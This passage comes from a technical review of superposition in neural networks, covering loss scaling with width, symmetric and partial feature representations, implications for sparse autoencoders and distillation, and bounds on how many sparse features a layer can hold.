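with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset. The result was a single shared exponent, a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they combined a published scaling law for the number of parameters with the relation between parameters and width, and obtained 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

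The loss of these models is compatible with a term that falls roughly as 1/m, but the fits don't establish that overlap causes it. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the measured overlaps would look much the same if training had done nothing to arrange the tokens. Other theories also predict a 1/m loss, including one mentioned by Liu and colleagues in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise that averages out as the network widens. The measurements also cover only the output matrix, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, they don't show what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

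Depth is a further problem, because wider models usually have more layers as well. If depth grows in proportion to width, a loss term that falls as one over the depth also looks like 1/m. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two by fitting

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + constant,

where τ measures training time and ℓ is the number of layers. The formula fits both Pythia and Chinchilla well. But these fits fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients, and for Pythia the width and depth terms rest on six models. Liu and Gore call the Pythia evidence for these two terms less conclusive and consider Chinchilla, with its wider range of shapes, better support. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so they couldn't separate the two coefficients at all.

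Liu and Gore also describe the more common view that the loss follows a power law because of power laws in the data, as happens under weak superposition. A more direct test would change the overlaps or the feature frequencies at fixed depth and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

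## What is the best representation of very many identical features?

Suppose thousands of features have the same probability p, distribution of strengths and importance. Relabelling them leaves the data unchanged, so a natural guess is that the best network treats them all alike. Cowsik and colleagues checked this guess on trained networks and then used it to calculate the loss.

Their network uses separate matrices to encode and decode, instead of W and its transpose. Its output is ReLU(Mx + b), where M, the product of the decoding and encoding matrices, is an n × n matrix of rank at most m. In the standard model, M is the Gram matrix W^T W.

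### What large trained networks have in common

In one trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of M were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The off-diagonal entries were much smaller and looked like noise around zero. Swapping two features would change M but hardly change these statistics.

Cowsik and colleagues mapped how this uniformity emerges as n grows, over a grid of values of p and m/n. With 128 features, the diagonal entries still varied noticeably, mainly where p and m/n were both small. With 8,192 features, every readout received nearly the same amount of interference.

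They also tested whether a few large entries dominate the interference. For each row they computed

Σ |M_ij|³ / (Σ M_ij²)^(3/2)

over the off-diagonal entries, and the value for the worst row fell towards zero as n grew. This is Lyapunov's ratio for the weights alone. The ratio for the interference itself also depends on how many features are active: even if all off-diagonal entries had the same size, 8,192 features would give 0.14 at p = 0.01 and 0.45 at p = 0.001.

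### A loss with three parameters

Let every diagonal entry of M equal a, the gain, and every bias equal b. The output for feature i is then

ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b),

where ν_i is the interference from all other features divided by a. The other features determine ν_i completely, but output i has no separate access to them and can't subtract it, so the interference acts as noise. If it is Gaussian, only its mean and standard deviation σ matter, and the bias can absorb the mean. The individual off-diagonal entries drop out of the problem.

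The loss per feature is

L = (1 − p) L_off + p L_on,

with

L_off = E[ReLU(aν + b)²] and L_on = E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²].

Here u is the strength of an active feature, uniform between 0 and 1. The first term measures false activations of absent features, and the second measures errors on active ones. The parameters a and b can take any value. A smaller σ gives a lower loss, but the width limits how small σ can be.

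### The smallest possible noise

Rescale M so that its diagonal entries are 1. Each input has variance p/3 − p²/4 = (4p − 3p²)/12. The noise variance, averaged over features, is this number times

(1/n) × (sum of all squared entries of M − n).

For a Gram matrix, the Welch bound already limits this sum. But M doesn't have to be symmetric when the encoder and decoder are separate. Cowsik and colleagues therefore write M = QUQ†, where Q is unitary (a rotation that may have complex entries), Q† is its inverse, and U is upper triangular with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The rotation preserves the sum of squared entries, and the entries above the diagonal of U can only add to it. The sum is therefore at least Σ|λ_i|², which is at least n²/m by the same argument as in the Welch bound. This gives

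σ² ≥ (4p − 3p²)/12 × (n/m − 1).

Equality requires U to be diagonal with m equal non-zero eigenvalues. M is then n/m times an orthogonal projection onto an m-dimensional subspace, and all diagonal entries of that projection are m/n. Every such M can be written as W^T W, where the columns of W form a tight frame. A separate decoder therefore can't reduce the noise below what tied weights achieve.

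At p = 0.01 and m/n = 0.1, the variance of one input is 0.0033 and n/m − 1 is 9. The smallest possible σ² is their product, 0.030, so σ is at least about 0.17.

### A matrix that reaches the bound

Cowsik and colleagues construct such a matrix from a Hadamard matrix H, whose entries are all ±1 and whose rows are perpendicular. It exists whenever n is a power of two. Number the rows and columns from 0 to n − 1 in binary. The entry in row i and column j is −1 if i and j have a 1 in common at an odd number of positions, and +1 otherwise. (Their printed formula uses exclusive-or instead, which would give a matrix of rank one.) Now choose a set S of m rows at random and define

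R_ij = (1/m) Σ_{k in S} H_ik H_kj.

Each diagonal entry of R is an average of m ones, so it equals 1. Because the rows of H are perpendicular, R is n/m times a projection and attains the noise bound. With n = 4, rows 1, 2 and 3 give the four corners of a tetrahedron, and rows 1 and 2 give two opposed pairs.

The entry R_ij depends only on which binary digits of i and j differ. Every row of R therefore contains the same numbers in a different order, and all features receive noise with the same variance at any n. Plotted as an image, R has a fractal pattern resembling a Persian rug, which gave the paper its title. Trained weights show no such pattern, but after optimising a and b numerically, Cowsik and colleagues found that R had essentially the same loss as trained networks across the compression ratios they plotted.

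Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner used similarly structured vectors, with entries ±1/√m taken from finite-field theory, to prove how much a network with an odd-power activation can gain from superposition. They doubt that gradient descent finds such structured weights, but the three-parameter loss is the same for any tight frame with equal-length vectors and Gaussian interference.

### The best gain and bias

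With σ at its minimum, only a and b remain. The table shows the results of numerically minimising the three-parameter loss at p = 0.01. Losses are percentages of a feature's variance, which is the error from always outputting the mean.

| m/n | σ | Best gain | Best bias | Loss with ReLU | Loss of best linear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 30% | 90% |
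| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.3 | −0.26 | 7% | 70% |

In the narrowest network, the noise is as large as a typical strength, and the best symmetric choice is to output almost nothing. At m/n = 0.1, the ReLU network removes 70% of the error, compared with 10% for the linear network.

It still makes many mistakes. Without interference, a feature needs a strength above about 0.39 to produce any output. About half of the remaining squared error comes from active features whose output is non-zero but inaccurate, 31% from active features whose output is zero, and 18% from false activations. False activations make up about two thirds of all non-zero outputs, but their average size is only 0.09.

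### Two regimes of the loss

For small p and m much smaller than n, the smallest noise variance is approximately pn/(3m), so the ratio of m/n to p determines the network's best possible performance. Since np = E, this is the ratio of the width m to the expected number of active features E.

If m/n is far below p, σ is much larger than 1 and the readout contains almost no information about its own feature. The loss per feature approaches the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, or about p/3. Cowsik and colleagues give p/3 − p²/9 as the lowest possible value in this limit, but a constant output of p/2 gives a lower loss.

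If m/n is far above p, the noise is small, and the question is how negative to make the bias. Keep the gain at 1 for now and set b = −tσ. The loss from absent features is then at most

(σ²/2) e^(−t²/2).

Absent features outnumber active ones by about 1/p to 1, so the network has to make this error smaller than the error on an active feature by a factor of order p. This requires e^(−t²/2) to be about p, which gives

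b ≈ −σ √(2 log(1/p)).

The bias lowers the output of every active feature by tσ, which adds t²σ² to its squared error. The noise adds σ², and weak features that fall below the cut-off add an error of order (tσ)³. The leading part of the total is pσ²t², so the loss is at most of order

(p²n/m) log(1/p).

Dividing by p shows that the error per active feature now goes to zero, whereas in the first regime it stays at 1/3.

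A gain above 1 makes up for part of the bias. The extra output (a − 1)u best cancels a shift of |b| when a − 1 = |b| E[u]/E[u²] = 1.5|b|, and this leaves only a quarter of the squared error that the shift causes. The trained network with 512 features had a bias of −0.18, for which the rule gives a gain of 1.27, close to the measured 1.29. Guo and colleagues worked out the constant that results from this adjustment. For strengths between 0 and 1, their formula becomes

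L ≈ (1/6)(p²n/m) log(1/p).

At p = 0.01 and m/n = 0.1 this gives 0.0008, compared with 0.0010 from the full minimisation.

The rarer the features are, the fewer dimensions the network needs. At p = 0.0001, one dimension per hundred features is enough to reduce the three-parameter loss to about 5% of its starting value. This explains why Cowsik and colleagues saw the loss in their trained networks drop suddenly, starting when m/n reached about p.

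### Would a different decoder do better?

A negative bias is a crude way to suppress noise, so another activation function might do better. Cowsik and colleagues derive a lower limit for every decoder that computes each output from its own readout. The limit also applies to decoders that first select which features to keep. In the derivation, they give the decoder the correct list of active features, so it only has to estimate each strength u from y = u + ν.

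The best estimate of u is its average given y, and the mean squared error of that estimate is the variance of u given y. If y is at least σ away from both 0 and 1, the distribution of u given y is a Gaussian centred on y with standard deviation σ, cut off at 0 and 1. Its variance is at least a constant times σ², so the loss is at least of order pσ², or p²n/m. For small σ, nearly all active features have values away from 0 and 1, and this lower bound approaches pσ².

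They conclude that changing the activation function can improve the loss by at most a constant factor, but this holds only if logarithmic factors count as constant. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p), and with the constant from Guo and colleagues, the ReLU's loss exceeds pσ² by a factor of about ½ log(1/p). This factor is 2.3 at p = 0.01 and 4.6 at p = 0.0001. A hard threshold, which sets readouts below a cut-off to zero and leaves the others unchanged, can remove it in the limit of small noise because it doesn't shift active features as a bias does.

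### Is the symmetric solution optimal?

Cowsik and colleagues observed the symmetry in trained networks and then assumed it in the calculation, but didn't prove that the best weights have it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the analysis as heuristic. The noise bound itself is a theorem for any M with a constant diagonal, but σ determines the loss only if the interference is Gaussian.

The Hadamard construction shows how much this assumption matters. With m = n/2, choosing the rows whose number has a 1 at a given binary position, rather than random rows, gives opposed pairs of features. Choosing the rows with a 0 at that position gives identical pairs. Both matrices have equal diagonals and attain the noise bound, so σ is the same as for a random choice. At p = 0.01, however, the loss per feature is 0.000017 for opposed pairs, about 0.00009 for Gaussian interference and 0.0017 for identical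 pairs.

At m = n/2, opposed pairs have less than a fifth of the loss of the Gaussian solution, and they also treat every feature alike. If large trained networks match the Gaussian loss at this width, training did not find the better arrangement. An apparent match on a linear-scale plot wouldn't establish that they do, because both losses are below 3% of a feature's variance and the difference would be hard to see.

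Guo and colleagues independently tested the assumptions by training networks with 10,000 features, 10 of them active on average. They forced all feature vectors to have the same length but left their directions free. The mean squared overlap reached the tight-frame minimum at every width they tested. The interference was close to Gaussian at small m/n. At larger m/n it became skewed, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian of the same variance. The loss formula matched the trained loss when they replaced the Gaussian with the measured distribution of the interference. The main error therefore comes from assuming a Gaussian shape, not from treating interference as independent noise.

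In narrow networks, treating all features alike can be worse than representing only some of them. At p = 0.01 and m/n = 0.01, the symmetric solution leaves 98% of the variance unexplained, while representing only a tenth of the features would leave 93%.

The calculation also assumes that features are independent. Guo and colleagues kept the features interchangeable but let the number active in each input vary more or less than it would under independence. With 20 features active on average and 500 dimensions, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the variance of the number active, because inputs with many active features produce more noise. Cowsik and colleagues suggest studying data in which each feature is correlated with only a few others, but they don't solve that case.

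### What follows for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models. A sparse autoencoder maps a model's internal activations to a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, using a matrix, a bias and usually a ReLU. This map has the same form as the toy model's decoder, and Cowsik and colleagues argue that it has the same weakness. In their analysis, the error at high sparsity comes mostly from errors in estimating the strengths of active features, not from errors in identifying which features are active. They therefore expect little improvement from modifications that only improve the selection of active features, such as adding a gate or keeping the k largest values. As evidence, they cite published loss curves for different sparse autoencoders, which scale similarly and differ mainly by a constant factor.

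The worked example at p = 0.01 and m/n = 0.1 is less discouraging, because missed features and false activations cause about half the error there. The toy model's lower limit doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders, because they also have to learn the feature directions from activations, usually with a penalty on the number or size of active values, and because real features are neither equal nor independent.

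To do better than this limit, a decoder would have to remove the interference in each readout. It can do so by estimating all features together, because the interference depends on the other active features. Compressed sensing methods do this by searching for a sparse input that reproduces the whole hidden vector, and they can recover sufficiently sparse inputs without error if they know the encoding matrix. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders need a more complex architecture when precise feature strengths matter, for example when researchers insert the reconstruction back into a language model and want its later layers to work as before.

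They also ask how a network can compute with features in superposition if each layer's readouts are noisy and the errors build up. They propose that networks compute without first separating the features, separate them over several layers, perform only simple computations, or actively correct errors.

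## When does the best representation leave some features out?

A very narrow network does better by dropping some features than by treating them all alike, because dropped features have no vectors and so cause no interference. Guo and colleagues found that trained networks drop features even when nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another.

### Two groups of identical features

They trained the standard toy model at many widths, with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Every feature vector started with length one and a random direction. They used no weight decay, so only the loss could shrink a vector.

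In narrow networks, the feature vectors split into two groups. Represented features had vectors of nearly equal length, of order one, and the rest had vectors of length close to zero. The biases split in the same way. In wider networks, more features were represented, until every feature had a vector of about the same length. The critical width, m*, is the width at which the two groups become one.

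The order parameter is again r/n, the fraction of features represented. Very short vectors barely affect r. For example, if 3,000 of 10,000 vectors have squared length 1.2 and the others have squared length 0.01, r is about 3,117.

Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous because r/n rises to 1 without a jump. In the two-feature model, by contrast, a weight jumps when the best arrangement changes. Strictly, the transition is sharp only when E and m are both large but far smaller than n.

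A representation that leaves some features out still involves superposition. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions at every width tested, and the number of features per dimension was highest near the transition.

### The cost of one more feature

To predict r, Guo and colleagues use what they call the partial random projection approximation. It assumes that r features have vectors of the same length s and the same bias b, while the other n − r have no vector. With strengths uniform between 0 and 2 and the loss divided by n, the loss is

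L(r) = (r/n) L_rep + (1 − r/n) L_drop.

If the network outputs the mean, p, for a dropped feature, the error is the feature's variance:

L_drop = 4p/3 − p².

Trained networks usually output zero instead, because the bias of a dropped feature becomes negative and then no longer receives a gradient. The extra error is only p².

For a represented feature of strength v, the output is ReLU(s²(v + η) + b), where v is zero if the feature is absent. The interference η is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

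(4k/3) × (r − m)/(m(r − 1)),

where k is the number of represented features active in that input. The second factor is the mean-square Welch bound for r vectors, which is close to 1/m when r is much larger than m. Averaging the squared error over v, η and k, and minimising over s and b, gives L_rep. The last step is to choose the r between m and n that minimises L(r).

When the interference is small, L_rep has the same form as the loss of the symmetric solution, with r in place of n:

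L_rep ≈ (2/3)(p² r/m) log(1/p).

Setting this equal to the loss from dropping a feature, about 4p/3, gives a rough estimate of m*. At r = n, the two are equal when m is half of E log(n/E).

But this comparison leaves out part of the cost. A new feature also adds interference to the readouts of all the others. The total cost of the represented features, r L_rep, is proportional to r², so adding one feature costs twice the average. The best r therefore satisfies

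(4/3)(p² r/m) log(1/p) = 4p/3,

which gives r = m/(p log(1/p)). This reaches n at

m* = E log(n/E).

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the logarithm is 5.3 and m* is about 265. The rough estimate is 132. Doubling E to 100 raises m* to 461, which is less than double.

Below m*, the formula gives a constant number of features per dimension, about 38 in this example. Extra width therefore goes into representing more features, not into representing the same ones more accurately. Each represented feature has half the loss of a dropped one, so the total loss is

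- (4p/3)(1 − m/(2m*)) for m below m*;
- (4p/3) × m*/(2m) for m above m*.

At m*, the two expressions have the same value and the same slope, and only the curvature jumps. This fits a continuous transition.

### Why the constant is uncertain

If the strengths have mean v̄ and variance σ_v², the same calculation gives

m* = [4σ_v²/(v̄² + σ_v²)] × E log(n/E).

The factor in brackets is 1 for strengths between 0 and 2. It falls to zero when all strengths are equal, which would mean that even a very narrow network represents every feature. In trained networks, Guo and colleagues found instead that m* is largest when all strengths are equal and falls as they become more varied. Numerically minimising the full approximation does reproduce this trend.

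The formula fails because it assumes the bias is small compared with the strengths. At m = E log(n/E), the bias that suppresses false activations has size √(8/3), or about 1.6, for every n and E, and the largest strength is only 2.

Keeping the bias at its full size gives a better estimate. Let θ be the strength below which a feature produces no output when there is no interference. For strengths between 0 and 2,

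θ² ≈ (8/3)(p r/m) log(1/p).

When log(n/E) is large and the gain is optimal, the error on an active feature is θ²/4 + θ³/24. The simple formula includes only the first term. With both terms, the best r corresponds to θ ≈ 1.43, and m* becomes about 1.3 E log(n/E), or 344 for E = 50. In their comparison plots for these settings, Guo and colleagues treat trained networks as fully representing the features when m is at least 350.

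If every strength is 1, a larger gain can correct the shift exactly, as long as θ is below 1. The critical width is then 2E log(n/E), so the constant is larger for equal strengths than for varied ones, as it is in the trained networks.

### Comparison with trained networks

The growth law is well supported. When Guo and colleagues varied E and divided each width by E log(n/E), the transitions for different values of E lined up. The loss also behaved as predicted on both sides of the transition. Far below m*, it was close to L_drop, so it grew in proportion to E and depended only weakly on the width. Far above m*, it followed the formula for L_rep with r = n, so it grew roughly as E² and fell as 1/m. At m = 1,000 and E = 50, this formula gives 0.0009, about 13% of the loss from dropping everything.

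The split in vector lengths is the direct evidence that a network has dropped features. The loss curve also bends near m*, but the bend alone isn't enough to show this, because networks forced to give every feature the same length had a similar bend and couldn't drop any.

There is less evidence about what kind of transition this is. Physicists expect fluctuations to grow near a continuous phase transition, but across ten training runs per setting, the spread in r/n grew only mildly just below m*, and the relative spread in the loss had no peak. Guo and colleagues did not try to locate the critical point precisely.

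A much smaller experiment also fits the prediction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 160 identical features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. E is 1.6 and E log(n/E) is about 7, so the networks should represent every feature. The squared lengths of the feature vectors averaged 1.40, so the networks had kept them all, even though each feature's dimensionality was only about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 that Bal used to flag possibly dropped features. Low dimensionality can mean either that a feature is missing or that it shares space with many others, and the vector lengths distinguish the two cases.

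The critical width, m*, also depends on how much the number of active features varies between inputs. Guo and colleagues found that, with an average of 20 active features, m* increased as the number varied more. Below m*, this variation hardly affected the loss, because most of the loss came from dropped features.

### Where the symmetric solution applies

In the limit that Cowsik and colleagues used for the symmetric solution, with p and m/n fixed, the critical width becomes a critical ratio:

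m*/n ≈ p log(1/p), up to a constant.

At p = 0.01 this is 0.046, or about 0.06 with the factor of 1.3. Networks with m/n = 0.1 or 0.3 are above the boundary, where representing all features equally is better. The earlier example with m/n = 0.01, where dropping most features gave a lower loss, is below it.

Experimental results conflict below the boundary. If a network drops some features, the diagonal entries of its input-to-output matrix should vary widely, because the entries for dropped features are close to zero. Cowsik and colleagues attributed the variation in their smallest networks to size. The variation shrank across their whole grid as n grew, which is hard to reconcile with a partial phase inside the grid. But they used a separate decoder, and they stopped training as soon as the average loss over 100 batches failed to improve on the previous 100. Early stopping might have hidden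 a slow separation of the entries into two groups, but neither paper tests this.

Liu and colleagues also analyzed networks that represent every feature, but their negative weight decay kept the networks from freely dropping any. This probably matters little for their main experiments. With 10,240 features and E = 1, the critical width for equally frequent features is about 9 to 12, and the experiments used widths from 8 to 1,024. Their 1/m law therefore comes almost entirely from widths at which equally frequent features would all have vectors even without negative weight decay. The law would fail in a network of the same width with hundreds of active features.

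### Features that differ in frequency

Guo and colleagues also made the frequency of feature i proportional to i^(−ε), keeping E fixed. A larger ε makes the frequencies less equal. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average feature, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

As the width grows, features tend to gain vectors in order of frequency. Unequal frequencies raise m* because the last features to gain vectors are the rarest. Dropping one of them adds little to the loss, but representing it requires filtering out interference from all the others on nearly every input. The approximation reproduces this increase in m* if the represented group consists of the r most frequent features.

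The approximation predicts the loss less accurately above m*. It assumes all represented features have the same interference, so in the limit of large E the loss it predicts depends only on their average frequency. In trained networks, however, the loss fell as ε increased.

The networks lower their loss by giving frequent features more space. To measure this, Guo and colleagues use the leverage score, h_i, calculated from feature vectors rescaled to length one. Write u_i for the rescaled vectors and S for the sum of u_j u_j^T over the represented features. Then

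h_i = u_i^T S⁻¹ u_i.

As before, the scores add up to m, so h_i acts as the number of dimensions that feature i occupies. It also determines the feature's interference. If u_i is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, its squared overlaps with all vectors, including itself, add up to λ, while h_i equals 1/λ. This gives

Σ_{j≠i} (u_i · u_j)² = 1/h_i − 1.

For other vectors the relation is approximate, but it held closely for every feature in a trained network with 1,000 dimensions, E = 10 and ε = 0.2. The average score in that network is 0.1, and the squared overlaps of a feature with that score add up to 9. A feature with a score of 0.2 would have a sum of 4, and so less than half the interference variance.

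To find the best leverage scores, Guo and colleagues started from the solution for equal frequencies and calculated how it responds to small differences. A feature with above-average frequency gets a higher leverage score, a less negative bias and a slightly shorter vector. It receives less interference, so it needs less filtering. The loss falls in proportion to the sum of the squared frequency differences.

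Trained networks changed in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. The calculation assumes that every frequency is close to the average, which isn't true of a feature that is active five times as often. It also spreads each feature's overlaps evenly over all the others, whereas Liu and colleagues found that the most frequent features had small, nearly equal overlaps with one another.

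The distinction between represented and dropped features disappears when frequencies are too unequal. At ε = 2, the lengths vary continuously from feature to feature, even in narrow networks. Guo and colleagues find a clear transition only for ε up to about 1. Token frequencies in language have an exponent close to 1, at the edge of this range.

The theory has other limits. It assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, and it covers correlations only when all features remain interchangeable. The experiments used unlimited fresh data, so they don't address errors from a finite training set. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other architectures and losses.

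### Narrow students of a language model

The best evidence so far from language models comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the student is below a certain size, its loss levels off well above zero. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute part of this loss to features that don't fit into the student's hidden layers.

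They use an estimate from compressed sensing that each dimension can hold 1/(p log(1/p)) features. A layer then needs a width of np log(1/p) to hold all n features, which is again E log(n/E). They assume that a narrower student represents the most important features perfectly and drops the rest. But in Guo and colleagues' approximation, represented features also have errors, which near the boundary are about half as large as the error from dropping a feature.

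The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers to estimate n and E. In layer 12 they counted 28,665 features, with about 218 active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The critical widths for the other two layers were 1,147 and 1,186. For layer 8, the paper reports two conflicting averages for the number of active features, 235 and about 7,400, and only the lower one is close to the counts for the other layers.

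They then trained five students with the same depth as the teacher. The predicted loss is the total importance of the dropped features, where a feature's importance is its mean squared activation in the autoencoder.

| Student width | Features kept, predicted | Predicted loss from dropped features | Measured loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
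| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The two losses are in different units, so Sarkar and Deka fitted a straight line:

measured loss = 8.97 × predicted loss + 0.623.

The line explains 99.3% of the variation among the five students. Its constant term is close to 0.586, the loss of the student as wide as the teacher. The paper interprets this constant as a baseline that doesn't depend on width.

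The fit is weak evidence for a critical width. Every student was narrower than the predicted value of 1,065, so the experiment couldn't test whether the width-dependent loss disappears above it. A smooth power law in the width, plus a constant, fits the same five points slightly better. The narrower students also had far fewer parameters (18 million in the smallest, 405 million in the largest), so their higher loss might come from reduced computation rather than missing features.

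Sarkar and Deka trained linear classifiers to detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is French or contains code, from the hidden states. Accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and all six properties remained detectable in the student with 128 dimensions, which should have lost 88% of the features. They suggest that hundreds of features support each broad property and that the students lose mostly fine-grained ones. They did not observe individual features disappearing, and they propose testing their explanation by checking whether autoencoder features disappear in the predicted order as the student gets narrower.

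## How many features can a layer of given width hold?

With unlimited numerical precision, one hidden dimension could hold any number of on/off features. If each active feature i adds 2^(−i) to the hidden value h, the binary digits of h list the active features. But a neuron that reads h can't pick out a single digit, because its response only rises or only falls as h grows. A tiny error in h also corrupts the later digits. A layer's capacity therefore depends on the decoder, the inputs it has to handle and which errors matter.

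Limited precision restricts how many active features any decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues derive a limit by counting the distinguishable hidden vectors. If each of a layer's m coordinates can take L distinguishable values, there are at most L^m such vectors. With 256 values per coordinate, a layer with 4,096 dimensions carries at most 32,768 bits, just enough to specify which 6,000 of 100,000 features are active. The decoders below handle far fewer active features with the same layer width (m = 4,096) and total number of features (n = 100,000). In this section, k is the number of active features in an input.

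### Nearly perpendicular directions

The largest capacity figures come from counting directions. Let every entry of W be +1/√m or −1/√m with a random sign, so that every feature vector has length one. The probability that two given vectors have an overlap larger than μ in size is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap below μ as long as

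n ≤ exp(mμ²/4).

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) builds on this standard argument. In 4,096 dimensions, the argument gives 28,000 vectors for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 for μ = 0.2.

This count alone is a poor measure of capacity, because a layer has to store sums of feature vectors. An overlap of 0.1 is harmless when one feature is active, but with 20 active features, overlaps of that size can add up to 2, twice the signal of a feature with strength 1.

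### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues take sums into account. They give each feature a fixed readout vector r_i, which may differ from its feature vector w_i. The readout r_i · h must be within ε of x_i for every input with at most k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

A sufficient width follows from the packing argument. Use the feature vectors themselves as readout vectors and keep every overlap below ε/k. Even if all k contributions have the same sign, they add up to less than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing formula gives

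m = 4k² log(n)/ε².

For ε = 1/2, this guarantees 4 active features at m = 4,096 and n = 100,000.

The harder result is that no other choice of vectors does much better. If n is larger than 5k³/ε², the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) × log(n/k),

with a constant that depends on ε. The proof looks at the n-by-n matrix of inner products r_i · w_j. Its diagonal entries are close to 1 and its rank is at most m. No row can have 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. At least k of them would share a sign, and activating those k features would push the readout off by more than ε.

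A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair with an inner product larger than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are so many such pairs that some row has at least 2k of them, which is a contradiction.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this limit. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for on/off features when the output only has to be positive for active features and zero for the others. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts, so if its output separates active from inactive cases, a threshold on the linear readout also does.

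The overlaps between feature vectors don't determine what a decoder with separate readout vectors can read. For example, let c_i, a and b be nearly perpendicular vectors, and let the feature vectors be w_i = c_i + λa and the readout vectors r_i = c_i + λb. For large λ, all the feature vectors point in almost the same direction, and so do all the readout vectors, yet r_i · w_j is still close to 1 for i = j and close to 0 otherwise. The overlaps do matter in the standard toy model, because its decoder is W^T.

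### Solving for all features together

A decoder that estimates all features jointly needs much less width. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, picks the input with the smallest sum of absolute feature strengths among all inputs that would produce the observed h. For a suitable W, it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, including their strengths, at a width of order k log(n/k). This width grows roughly linearly with k instead of nearly quadratically.

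The constant is known for random Gaussian feature vectors and typical inputs with non-negative strengths. In this case, Li and colleagues give the width needed for basis pursuit as about 2k log(n/k). For a width of m = 4,096 and n = 100,000 features, this first-order formula allows about k = 365 active features.

Shi and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on W as well as on the decoder. W must approximately preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse input, and small pairwise overlaps are a poor test of that. When n is much larger than m, a proof that uses only the largest overlap works only for up to about √m active features, because the Welch bound keeps that overlap above roughly 1/√m. Basis pursuit also has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of neurons can't do.

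### A threshold on each readout: random inputs

The toy model's own decoder falls between these cases. It reads each feature separately, using its bias and ReLU as a threshold. The interference is of order √(k/m) on random inputs and k/√m in the worst case, where all its terms have the same sign. Keeping the interference below a fixed threshold therefore requires a width of order k for random inputs and k² for the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

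Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both cases for features of strength 1. For random inputs, they choose the bias

b_i = −1/2 − p Σ_{j≠i} w_i · w_j,

assuming feature vectors of length one. The second term cancels the average interference, so the number entering the ReLU is

(x_i − 1/2) + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)(x_j − p).

Without the sum, this would be 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one. The output has the correct signs as long as the sum's absolute value is below 1/2.

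The terms of the sum are independent and have mean zero. None is larger than the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between two feature vectors. If the vectors form a tight frame, the variance of the sum is at most E/m. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of this kind, gives

P(|sum| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −(t²/2) / (E/m + μt/3) ).

Set t = 1/2 and multiply by n, because any of the n readouts could fail. The probability of any mistake is then at most δ if

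E ≤ m [ 1/(8 log(2n/δ)) − μ/6 ].

When μ is much smaller than 1/log n, this allows E up to order m/log n.

At m = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the smallest coherence the Welch bound permits is 0.0153. For a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives

4,096 × (0.00744 − 0.00255) ≈ 20 active features.

A stricter error criterion lowers this number. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give a condition under which every output, after doubling, is within ε of the correct strength. At ε = 1/2, this condition allows only about 2 active features.

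### A threshold on each readout: worst-case inputs

For worst-case inputs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact test. Consider feature i. If it is inactive, the bias has to cancel the largest possible positive interference from k other features. If it is active, its readout has to survive that bias together with the most negative interference from k − 1 others. A suitable bias exists if and only if, for every i,

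(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in size) < |w_i|².

If a feature has fewer overlaps of one sign than the sum requires, the missing terms count as zero. Sorting each row of the Gram matrix is enough to check the condition. The corresponding exact condition for basis pursuit is hard to verify for a given W.

In an equiangular tight frame, every overlap is +μ or −μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that for n > m + 1, at least one row has enough overlaps of each sign for both sums to reach their full size. The test then becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1. When n is much larger than m, μ is close to 1/√m, so k can be at most about √m/2.

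Their example is a frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, for which μ = 1/7. With three active features, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7, and an active feature's is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7. A threshold of 4/7 therefore identifies any three active features. With four active features, an inactive feature's readout can reach 4/7 and an active feature's can fall to 4/7, so no threshold works for every input.

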